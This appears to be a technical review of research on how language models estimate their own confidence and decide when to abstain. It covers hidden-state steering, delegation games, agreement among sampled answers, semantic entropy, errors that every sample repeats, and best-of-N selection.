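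A rise of 0.1 in GPT-4o's confidence, measured as a calibrated probability, lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Question difficulty, topic and the availability of relevant Wikipedia text each had roughly a tenth of that effect. But confidence alone left most of the variation in abstention unexplained (a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The paper reports that GPT-4o abstained half the time at 77% confidence, although its published coefficients for confidence alone give 56%. Abstention rates differed widely between models, ranging from 27% to 82%, and the researchers dropped Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

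### Changing the confidence and changing the rule

To get causal evidence, Kumaran and colleagues altered the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B in the third phase. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. On 25 of them, it gave its best option much more probability than abstaining, and on the other 25 the difference was small. They subtracted one group's average hidden state from the other's to get a direction, then added or subtracted a small multiple of that direction while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

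Gemma normally abstained on about 28% of these. The strongest push towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

This direction clearly controls abstention. It is less certain that it represents confidence in the answer, because the researchers chose the questions partly by how much probability Gemma gave to abstaining. A direction that encoded only a readiness to pick the fifth option would pass the same test. The researchers also attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from abstention to the real options, but in a model that always outputs its most probable option, a drop in abstention follows almost automatically from that shift.

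Making Gemma more cautious only slightly improved its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer. Its accuracy rose from 53.7% when it answered 93% of the questions to 59.2% when it answered a third of them.

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to answer only if it was more than T% confident, with T ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. At a calibrated confidence of 80%, a model that followed this instruction exactly would switch from answering to abstaining at a T of 80. GPT-4o abstained half the time at a T of about 46, Qwen at 67 and DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model at 76. The switch was also gradual, so GPT-4o often answered when its confidence was below the threshold and abstained when it was above. Each 10-point rise in T increased the accuracy of GPT-4o's answers by only about 1.1 points.

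The original wording had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until T reached 80. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and kept the one under which Gemma always abstained at a T of 100. An operator can therefore use a number in the prompt to make a model abstain more or less often, but has to find the right number, and perhaps the right wording, by testing them and marking the answers.

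### Abstaining on a poor signal

The verbal ratings separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 across the four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probability. (The 0.90 that the paper's main text gives for GPT-4o's token probability comes from the separate calibration questions.) But the ratings helped predict which questions a model would abstain on, even after Kumaran and colleagues accounted for token probability, difficulty and topic. This held for all four models in both the second and fourth phases, though the improvement for DeepSeek in the fourth was tiny. Token probability also improved predictions based on the ratings.

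The paper interprets the ratings as the product of an evaluation separate from the process that picks the answer. It also suggests that models can detect errors using information that the token probabilities leave out. This second claim goes further than the data, because the ratings improved the prediction of abstention, not of errors. A model might respond more cautiously to some kinds of question, giving lower ratings and abstaining more often whether or not it can answer correctly.

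Gemma's hidden state fits that less flattering account. Even after Kumaran and colleagues removed what both confidence scores explained, the state just before the answer predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. They also trained a probe to predict correctness from the same state, but what it picked up beyond the two scores predicted abstention only about as well as chance (AUROC 0.51). So something besides confidence influences abstention, and it doesn't appear to be better knowledge of which answers are right. The researchers have not identified it.

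### Handing a question to a teammate

A model can state a plausible confidence without consulting any internal signal. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report on the forum LessWrong, avoids this problem by scoring only what models do. In its Delegate Game, a model first answers a set of questions, which gives a baseline. It then sees a teammate's record on new questions from the same source, so that it can judge how good the teammate is. Finally, it sees the baseline questions again, one at a time, and either answers each one or delegates it to the teammate. The aim is to get as many right as possible between them.

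A model that can identify which questions are hard for it will delegate those, and its accuracy in the game will exceed its baseline. Eight of 11 models exceeded their baseline on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers.

The two question sets differ in both subject and format, so the report swapped the formats. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded when given four options, and most did much worse on the science questions when they had to write the answer themselves. These results may suggest that models need to see the right answer before they can tell whether they know it.

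The errors suggest instead that some models had a usable confidence signal but set the wrong threshold for answering. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o answered too many questions itself, while Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet delegated too many. Other models lost accuracy because their answers changed between the baseline and the game. An unsure model that guesses again still has a one-in-four chance of being right when there are four options, but almost no chance when it has to produce a name or a date.

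To avoid both problems, the report correlates each decision to answer or delegate with whether the model had been right at baseline. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model kept exactly the questions it could answer. The formats differed much less on this measure, and most models scored above zero on all the sets. The highest correlation was 0.32. At that level, a model that knows half the answers and delegates half the questions keeps 66% of the questions it would get right and 34% of those it would get wrong.

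Even this may overstate self-knowledge, since a model can guess whether a question is hard from cues such as its length. Grok 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek still had a significant link on all four sets after the report controlled for some of these cues. The report did not control for every cue, so the remaining link is an upper estimate of self-knowledge.

GPT-4o answered too readily in the Delegate Game but abstained on more than half of the questions that Kumaran and colleagues adapted from the same source. The two results are compatible because the formats and prompts differed, but they suggest that a model's degree of caution varies with the prompt. The correlation in the Delegate Game is also modest compared with what an operator can get from token probabilities.

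### Accepting and declining paid work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine contracts, each to write a short Python program. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if the program passed its tests and lost $1 if it failed. Declining cost nothing. Before each decision, the model stated its chance of success, and it could see all earlier contracts, programs and results. The researchers ran 512 series.

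Half of the tasks were ones that every model in the original line-up had solved in advance, and half were ones that every model had failed. Accepting all of them or none of them would therefore earn nothing on average, and a perfect judge would make 50 cents per contract. In general,

average profit = ½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

All the models overestimated their chance of success. The average chance they stated was above 50% on the first contract and still above 50% on the ninth, even though half of their attempts at the earlier contracts would have failed. The instructions had also told them to treat failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence.

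Experience changed some models' decisions more than their estimates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates somewhat but accepted far fewer contracts, only about half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts nearly as often as before and roughly broke even. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned more with experience.

These models had learned very little about which tasks they could do. Their AUROC barely rose, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did not rise at all. They earned more because they accepted fewer tasks. For example, a model that accepted 90% of the solvable tasks and 80% of the unsolvable ones would earn 5 cents per contract. If it accepted only 59% and 41%, it would earn about 9 cents, although it would separate the two kinds of task no better than before.

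Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, and that the problem lay in the estimates. In one of two checks, they look for a cut-off in a model's estimates above which it accepts every contract and below which it declines every one, allowing a different cut-off for each level of accumulated profit. Nearly all decisions fitted this pattern, but the format made that likely, since each model wrote its estimate immediately before its decision in the same reply.

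The other check derives how much each model valued money and asks whether more was always better. At the cut-off probability p, a model with wealth w should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility function u must satisfy

p × (u(w + 1) − u(w)) = (1 − p) × (u(w) − u(w − 1))

The calculation sets one step in u to 1, and for any p between 0 and 1 this equation then makes every other step positive too. Every model was therefore bound to pass, so the only evidence for rationality comes from the cut-offs.

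The cut-offs were above 50%, higher than maximising expected profit requires. Barkan and colleagues call this risk aversion, but it could equally be a rough correction for inflated estimates. If a model is right only half the time when its estimate is 80%, it can sensibly decline at 75% without being risk-averse.

The set-up may make the models look better than they are, because tasks that all of them solve or all of them fail should be easier to tell apart than borderline ones. But it also handicaps them, because they had to estimate and decide without working through the problem.

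### Whether the self-knowledge belongs to the model

When a model declines a hard question, it may be using information about its own abilities or about which questions language models generally get wrong. Moran and Whiting tried to separate the two by comparing 20 models on six sets of questions, from general knowledge to mathematics and scientific programming. They asked each model whether it could answer each question, yes or no, and separately had it try.

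The researchers first compare the models in pairs. One model might answer yes to 80% of the questions and the other to 50%, so the two will often give different replies even if they rank the questions identically. The researchers therefore assume that each model has a hidden score for every question and answers yes when the score passes the model's own threshold. They use the four counts (both yes, both no, and the two kinds of disagreement) to estimate the tetrachoric correlation, which measures how closely the hidden scores agree, whatever the thresholds.

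The next step was to look for a small number of scales, or factors, that would reproduce all the correlations among the 20 models. On general-knowledge questions, a single scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. The models largely agreed on which questions were hard and differed in how hard a question had to be before they answered no. The mathematics and programming questions produced no such clear scale, and the statistical assumptions failed on some of them.

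The key comparison uses only questions on which one model of a pair says yes and the other says no. If confidence reflects a model's own abilities, the model that says yes should be right more often than the other. Moran and Whiting measure this with a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The average τ was 0.037 on general knowledge, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on a more standard set of mathematics problems.

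Differences in overall ability explain some of that small signal. A stronger model may answer yes more often and also be right more often, even if its yes doesn't depend on the particular question. When the researchers compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every question set except the standard mathematics one. On that set, it came from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason. The reasoning models had often worked out the problem before replying that they could solve it. Between two reasoning models, the signal was no longer statistically significant.

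This undermines sending each question to whichever model reports the highest confidence. If two models rank questions the same way, only the one with the lower threshold will answer yes to a borderline question, so such a system would favour the most overconfident model. In this study, that would often have been one of Google's Gemini models. Measured accuracy on similar questions is a better guide. However, the result covers only yes-or-no claims made before answering, so a score computed from each model's finished answer might still add information.

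A sense of difficulty that models share can be enough for one model to decide whether to answer. Moran and Whiting had one or two typical models per set answer the same yes-or-no question 20 times, and measured how well the share of yes replies predicted whether the model was right. They compared this with the average opinion of all the models, and with a simple classifier that used features of the question and counts of words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the model's reasoning about its confidence. The table gives the AUROCs.

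| Questions | Model | Its own yes replies | All models' opinion | Word-counting classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
| Mixed exam subjects | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| Standard mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
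| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |
| Legal reasoning | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |

Most of these models could choose when to abstain somewhat better than chance, but polling other models about the question would usually work better. The classifier did best on legal reasoning, where the model's own replies were slightly worse than chance. It has to be trained on marked answers, and it also reads the question, so part of its success may come from recognising hard types of question. Even so, its results suggest that a model's reasoning about its confidence can contain information that is missing from its final yes or no.

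### Stating the payoffs in the prompt

One remedy is to tell the model the payoff for each outcome and let it decide whether to answer. Zong and colleagues do this with I-CALM, a prompt that also asks for a confidence rating with the answer and lists five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." In the main comparison, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only when its chance of being right, p, satisfies p − (1 − p) > 0.4, which means p must be above 70%.

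A model can have a low error rate because it abstained on many easy questions as well as all the difficult ones. To check whether it abstained on the right questions, Zong and colleagues asked for a best guess after each abstention and marked that too. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure facts. The last column is calculated from the published rates using I-CALM's payoffs.

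| Method | Coverage | Error among released answers | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers released | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 97% | 53.3% | 5% | 99% | −0.05 |
| Prompt permits "I don't know" | 29% | 22.0% | 88% | 47% | 0.45 |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32.3% | 66% | 82% | 0.37 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% | 64% | 81% | 0.34 |

I-CALM led to many fewer errors than asking the question alone, but a plain threshold on stated confidence did slightly better at the same coverage. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, however, I-CALM did better than the threshold. Zong and colleagues measure abstention quality by combining the share of wrong answers withheld with the share of right answers released. I-CALM improved this measure by an average of 28.7% across the three models.

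GPT-5 mini did not follow the payoffs, though. It should have released only answers with more than a 70% chance of being right, but 64.5% of those it released were right. It scored 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have scored by never answering. It scored highest when it was simply allowed to say "I don't know", because it needed to be far more cautious on these questions. The same permission was useless with Llama, which then answered only 0.2% of the questions.

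An operator can still adjust the payoffs. In further experiments, Zong and colleagues found that the announced reward for abstaining had more influence than any other part of the prompt, and that asking for a confidence rating kept models from abstaining indiscriminately. An operator with marked answers could raise the reward until the released answers were accurate enough, much as they would raise a confidence threshold. This has the advantage over a threshold that the model makes the decision in a single response, but every change to the reward means running the model again.

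### Training a model to abstain

Fine-tuning can train a model to abstain without a special prompt. Kumaran and colleagues describe two such methods. One samples several answers to each training question, measures how much their meanings differ, and trains the model to abstain when they differ widely. The other, Self-REF, trains a model to output special tokens that express its confidence.

A model trained this way may have learned to use its confidence, or it may have learned that questions with certain surface features usually call for "I don't know". Either would reduce errors on questions like those in the training set. To tell which the model has learned, researchers have to test it on questions from another source, where those features no longer predict its errors.

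Training for other purposes can affect abstention too. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers typically rewards a right answer and gives nothing for a wrong answer or for abstaining. Moran and Whiting point out that guessing then always has a higher expected reward than abstaining, however unlikely the guess is to be right. This is a reason to expect reasoning models to abstain too rarely, and AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, is subtitled *Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions*. Unanswerable questions test something different from hard ones, since a model can in principle spot a false premise or a missing fact without assessing its own abilities.

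In another experiment by Barkan and colleagues, on tasks that do have a solution, reasoning did not improve self-assessment. Ten model configurations worked on software problems with up to 70 tool calls each, and estimated their chance of success after every call. The reasoning configurations were no better calibrated than the others and no better at telling success from failure. GPT-5.1 became better at predicting its own success as it worked with reasoning switched off, but not with reasoning set to medium. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence also rose gradually on tasks they would eventually fail. An agent that used such estimates to decide when to give up would tend to continue too long.

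## Using agreement among samples as confidence

When a model is asked the same question repeatedly, it tends to give the same answer if it has learned it and different answers if it is guessing, so agreement among samples can serve as a confidence score. An operator draws N answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and takes the largest group's share as the confidence. Suppose ten samples place Albury in "New South Wales" four times, "NSW" twice, "Victoria" three times and "South Australia" once. The first two answers mean the same thing, so they form a group of six and the confidence is 0.6.

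The system usually returns the largest group's answer, which is a majority vote. It can also choose an answer another way and score it by the share of samples that match. Both methods need only the model's text.

### Temperature, grouping and semantic entropy

Agreement depends on the temperature as well as the model. Suppose a model gives "New South Wales" a probability of 0.6 and "Victoria" 0.4 at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature squares both probabilities before rescaling them to sum to one, which gives 0.69 and 0.31. At a temperature of 0.25 they are 0.84 and 0.16. Agreement rises although the model has not changed, so a threshold chosen at one temperature does not carry over to another. Researchers mostly sample at temperatures between 0.5 and 1.

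Software can group numbers and option letters by exact match, but free text is harder to group. A common method uses a small model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o instead, because simpler measures of similarity confuse paraphrases with near misses. Grouping errors change the score. If the software failed to match "NSW" with "New South Wales", agreement on Albury would fall from 0.6 to 0.4.

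Agreement ignores how the samples outside the largest group are spread. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, takes every group into account:

semantic entropy = −Σₖ P(k) log P(k)

Here P(k) is the total probability of the sampled answers in group k, rescaled so that the groups sum to one. Lower entropy means more confidence. For example, if six of ten samples give the same answer, agreement is 0.6 whatever the other four are. Entropy, calculated with simple counts in place of probabilities, is 0.67 if the other four share one answer and 1.23 if they are all different.

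Semantic entropy gives one number per question, so it is useful only for abstention. Even for that, its extra detail does not always make it better than plain agreement. For Llama 3.1 70B on questions with one right answer, Wang and colleagues measured a type-2 AUROC of 0.789 for semantic entropy and 0.802 for plain agreement.

### What more samples buy

If s is the share that an unlimited number of samples would give, the standard error of the measured share is

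√(s(1 − s) / N)

If the true share of samples that give the same answer is 0.6, the standard error of the measured share is about 0.15 with ten samples and 0.08 with 40. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. With only ten, a model could easily show agreement of 0.5 on one question and 0.7 on another even if it is equally consistent on both.

Small samples also overstate agreement when two answers are nearly equally likely, because the score is the share of samples that gave whichever answer came up more often. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the more frequent answer makes up an average of 62% of the samples when ten are drawn and 56% when 40 are drawn.

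Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of the model's consistency, but it does not make consistency a better indicator of correctness. A model that gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time will show about 90% agreement however many samples the operator draws.

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested whether drawing more samples improves confidence estimates, using Qwen3 8B on trivia questions. Agreement among ten samples had an ECE of 0.236 and an AUROC of 0.785, and 100 samples barely improved on this. The paper's method, DINCO, has the model propose alternative answers and rate each one in a separate prompt. If the ratings add up to more than 100%, DINCO scales them down, so a model that gives 60% to a birth year of 1980 and 60% to 1990 ends up with 50% for each. It then averages the result with agreement among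 five samples. DINCO did much better with ten calls to the model, with an ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.879, which suggests that adding a second kind of evidence helps more than drawing more samples.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement among samples with stated confidence in three reasoning models on 17 tasks. Agreement did worse than stated confidence at moderate numbers of samples. Combining the two scores with two samples raised AUROC by up to 12 points on average, and beat either score alone even when that score used many more samples.

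*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for two models, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three extra samples. These figures are unstable because the models made only nine and eight errors, and three extra samples allow only four different scores. Still, in four of the first model's nine errors and two of the second's eight, all three extra samples supported the wrong answer, which gave it the highest possible score.

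### An audit of agreement

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest direct test of agreement as a confidence score. It covers 265,000 answers that 53 students in a graduate computing course collected from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, drawing 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. The questions came from GPQA, which gives four options per question, and from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

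Ding correlated agreement among samples with whether the majority answer was right, in twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set. All twelve rank correlations were positive but modest, from 0.20 to 0.59. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* and put the AUROC between 0.61 and 0.85.

These are the results on GPQA. Three separate groups of runs used GPT-4.1 mini without asking for reasoning, so that row gives ranges.

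| Model | Average agreement | Error rate, all questions | Share with at least 80% agreement | Error rate among those |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.80–0.83 | 48–49% | 59–67% | 36–43% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 0.79 | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

Accepting GPT-4.1's answers whenever at least 80% of its samples agreed would have lowered the error rate by only four points, and about half of the accepted answers would still have been wrong. Samples from GPT-4.1, the largest model, agreed more often than those from GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions, but they were not correct more often. Mini gained the most from the threshold when it reasoned step by step, although the improvement in the correlation between agreement and correctness was only borderline.

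Agreement worked better on AIME for all three models, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.59 for the two smaller models and 0.31 for GPT-4.1. Wrong answers to a four-option question often agree because there are only three wrong options, whereas mistakes in a long calculation can lead to any of a thousand numbers.

The students wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions, using known model versions. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed with each other more than mini's did, 0.89 against 0.82, and both models were right 48% of the time. The difference in correlation was too small to be reliable. Some of the confident errors may be faults in the answer key, since Ding found a few GPQA questions that looked ambiguous or mislabelled.

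Newer models from Anthropic showed a similar pattern in a smaller check of 48 questions with ten samples each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers. A model's size or general reputation is therefore a poor guide to how far an operator can trust agreement among its samples.

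On multiple-choice questions, samples may agree partly on a letter rather than on an answer. Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions and found that mini's majority answer kept the same content across orders in only 35% of cases, and GPT-4.1's in 56%. Mini's accuracy also fell from 50% to 29%. Chance may explain part of this drop, or the model may have remembered the published order of the options. A preference for certain letters should not cause such a drop, because the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters before the shuffle.

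### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that agreement cannot catch. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, other errors became much rarer as models grew. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common, and therefore make up a larger share of a bigger model's errors.

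In four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy separated right answers from ordinary errors with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, which all the samples repeat, the AUROCs were 0.36 to 0.54. This drop follows almost entirely from the definition, since these errors have the highest possible agreement, so no right answer can have more.

The results for other scores are more informative, because the definition of self-consistent errors does not guarantee that those scores will fail. P(True) had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 on ordinary ones. Probes of the hidden states, trained on marked answers from the same set of questions, still reached 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors. The hidden states therefore contain some evidence of these errors that repeated sampling does not reveal.

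Zhang and colleagues examined why wrong answers get so many votes. For each question, they estimated how often a model gives each answer, using only its other runs, and simulated independent draws at those rates. For five open models of 9 to 122 billion parameters, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement found in runs where the majority was wrong. For the GPT-4.1 models in Ding's data, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. Letting the rates vary from run to run more than accounted for the rest. Such variation is plausible because the students used different prompts.

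Fifty samples from a model are all drawn from the same probability distribution, so they don't amount to 50 separate examinations of the question. If the answer the model gives most often is wrong, drawing more samples will keep supporting it.

### Whether a second model helps

A second model may not repeat the first model's errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, meaning it gave the same wrong answer across samples. They then had a second model read the first model's answer and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states to detect errors. Combining this probe with the first model's own probe raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87.

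Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the meaning of answers from five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten long-answer tasks. They used neither marked answers nor the models' hidden states. When a model's sampled answers agreed with each other, its wrong answers differed more from the other models' answers than its right ones did. Adding this disagreement between models to the self-consistency score improved abstention.

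Ding's results are less encouraging because different models often chose the same wrong answer. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Their preferences for particular answer letters alone would have produced a match about 31% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched GPT-4.1 on 10 of 14 shared errors, and Claude Opus 4.7 matched it on 6 of 12, though the last result could be chance.

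These figures do not contradict the 9.6%, because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues also included questions that the second model got right, and counted an error as shared only if the second model repeated it in every sample. Still, if GPT-4.1 was wrong on about half of the 46 questions in Ding's comparison, Claude Haiku repeated roughly two in five of GPT-4.1's errors. Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but on hard multiple-choice questions their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right.

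### Questions with several right answers

Agreement can also be low when the model is right. Wang and colleagues give the example of asking a model to name an over-the-counter drug for a headache. In 20 samples, the model answers ibuprofen 12 times, acetaminophen six times and incorrectly twice. It is right 90% of the time, but the agreement score is 0.6 if the system returns ibuprofen and 0.3 if it returns acetaminophen. If a model divided its samples evenly among six right answers, every sample would be right but the agreement score would be only 0.17.

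To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues wrote 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers. They varied the number of right answers by changing only the range in questions such as "Name one person who received {award} between {lower_year} and {upper_year}". As the number of right answers rose from one to six, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 48% to 62%, while the average agreement among its samples fell from 0.51 to 0.36.

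Agreement fell by 0.154 for the 70-billion-parameter model and by 0.056 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger model can produce more of the right answers, so its samples alternate among more of them. Using a single agreement threshold across mixed questions is therefore especially risky, because it would withhold many of the answers that a capable model is most likely to get right.

The proposed remedy, semantic confidence aggregation, adds up the probabilities of all the sampled answers instead of grouping them and counting the largest group. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 70B.

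| Score | One right answer | One, two, four or six right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aggregated probability | 0.805 | 0.767 |
| Agreement | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.789 | 0.725 |
| P(True), with the other samples in the prompt | 0.760 | 0.711 |

The gain is small, and the new score also gets worse when the questions are mixed. Its formula explains both results. An answer with probability q turns up in about 20q of 20 samples and adds q each time, so it contributes about 20q² to the total. One right answer with probability 0.9 gives a total of 16.2, but two with probability 0.45 each give 8.1, so the score still falls by half when the probability is split between two right answers. Unlike agreement, the score distinguishes this case from one answer at 0.45 among scattered errors, which scores only about 4. Agreement would be 0.45 in both cases.

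These totals can exceed one, so they can rank answers but cannot serve as probabilities. Unlike plain agreement, the method also needs token probabilities. On 500 questions from Natural Questions, which typically have one right answer, plain agreement had the higher AUROC, 0.780 against 0.756.

### Estimating agreement from two answers per question

Repeated sampling is expensive if the system has to do it for every user. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, move the work to a preparation stage and draw only two answers per question. Each pair either matches or does not, which says little about that question. But each match is like the toss of a coin whose chance of heads is the model's true agreement with its first answer. Averaging over many questions with a similar score U therefore gives their average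 agreement S:

E[match | U] = E[S | U]

Suppose that the first answers to 200 questions each have an average token probability close to 0.8, and that the second answer matches the first on 140 of them. The method then assigns a confidence of 0.70 to new answers with that token probability. This estimate uses 400 answers and has a standard error of about 0.03. Measuring each question's agreement with ten samples would have taken 2,000 answers. In practice, the method fits a step function that never decreases as the token probability rises, and no one has to mark any answers to fit it. The system then generates one answer to each new question and looks up its confidence.

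Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and factual questions, in 36 combinations. The averages were:

| Score | Answers per question in use | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability | 1 | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Token probability, adjusted by pooled matches | 1 | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| Stated confidence | 1, plus a rating | 0.268 | 0.635 |
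| Agreement among 100 samples | about 100 | 0.090 | 0.836 |

Pooling cut the calibration error by about two-thirds but did not improve the ranking, because it changes the scores' values but barely changes their order. A variant that trains a small predictor to estimate agreement from the model's hidden states raised AUROC to 0.708, still far below the 0.836 for actual agreement. An operator can therefore get calibrated percentages with little computation, but has a reason to draw the samples if the goal is to pick out doubtful answers.

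Pooled matches are better calibrated than the 100-sample agreement they estimate because averaging over many questions lets those where agreement is too high offset those where it is too low. This reduces expected calibration error (ECE) but doesn't make the confidence for any single question more accurate.

Zollo and colleagues prove that, with enough questions, the adjusted score becomes calibrated to agreement, whatever score it started from. The guarantee does not extend to correctness. If a model often repeats its errors, agreement will overstate its accuracy, and the adjusted score will be too high by the same amount. The guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble those used to fit the adjustment. When the researchers fitted it on one set of mathematics problems and applied it to another, ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the unadjusted token probability.

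### When to use agreement

Agreement is the preferable score when the operator sees only text, each question has one short right answer, and there are many ways to be wrong. Mathematics fits this description best. Zollo and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.037 on mathematics and 0.144 on factual questions for agreement among 100 samples. Whether agreement ranks answers better than P(True) depends on the model. On trivia questions with Qwen3 1.7B, Wang and Stengel-Eskin measured AUROCs of 0.780 for ten-sample agreement and 0.720 for P(True). With Qwen3 8B, they measured 0.785 for agreement and 0.817 for P(True).

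Token probabilities are worth trying first when they are available and the answers are short, because they need no extra samples. On SimpleQA, Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that the probability of the whole answer had an AUROC of 0.800 for GPT-4.1 and 0.773 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.750 and 0.748 for agreement among ten samples.

Before relying on agreement, an operator should measure the error rate among unanimous answers. This takes a few hundred questions like the ones users will ask, with answers sampled at the temperature the system will use and marked right or wrong. No agreement threshold can remove an error that every sample repeats, so this rate is roughly the lowest error rate that agreement can achieve. If 20% of unanimous answers are wrong and the target is 5%, drawing more samples will not reach the target, and the operator needs a second score or a second model.

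The answers with low agreement also need checking. If many of them are right, an agreement threshold would withhold good answers. Either the questions have several right answers or the software is counting paraphrases as different answers. For multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options between samples and counting votes by an option's content rather than its letter keeps a preference for one letter from looking like confidence in one answer.

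## Choosing one of N answers by the model's own confidence

Best-of-N selection samples N answers to a question, scores each one by the model's own confidence and returns the one with the highest score. The sampling temperature has to be high enough for the answers to differ. If the scores are based on token probabilities, scoring adds little compute beyond that needed to generate the N answers.

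### Finding a right answer and picking it

Since a rule can return a right answer only when the samples contain one, its accuracy is a product:

accuracy = pass@N × selection rate

The selection rate is the share of questions on which the rule picks a right answer, counting only questions where at least one sample is right. Suppose each sample is right with probability 0.3, independently of the others. With eight samples, pass@8 is 94%. If the score carries no information about which of the eight are right, the system is in effect choosing at random, so its accuracy is still 30% and its selection rate is 30/94, or 32%. Drawing more samples would raise pass@N further and lower the selection rate by the same factor.

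*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) reports a large gap of this kind. Qwen3.5 27B answered 1,837 questions about long videos, each with six options. A single sample was right 55.6% of the time. Pass@8 was 78.8%, but majority voting over the same eight samples reached only 58.9%. With 16 samples, pass@N rose to 82.5% and voting stayed at 59.0%.

The paper treats the 20 points between voting and pass@8 as accuracy that a better selection rule could recover, which is optimistic for multiple-choice questions. Eight random guesses among six options include the right one 77% of the time, so some of the right answers in the pool are probably lucky guesses. A confidence score can't distinguish lucky guesses from wrong ones, because the model has no more evidence for one than for the other.

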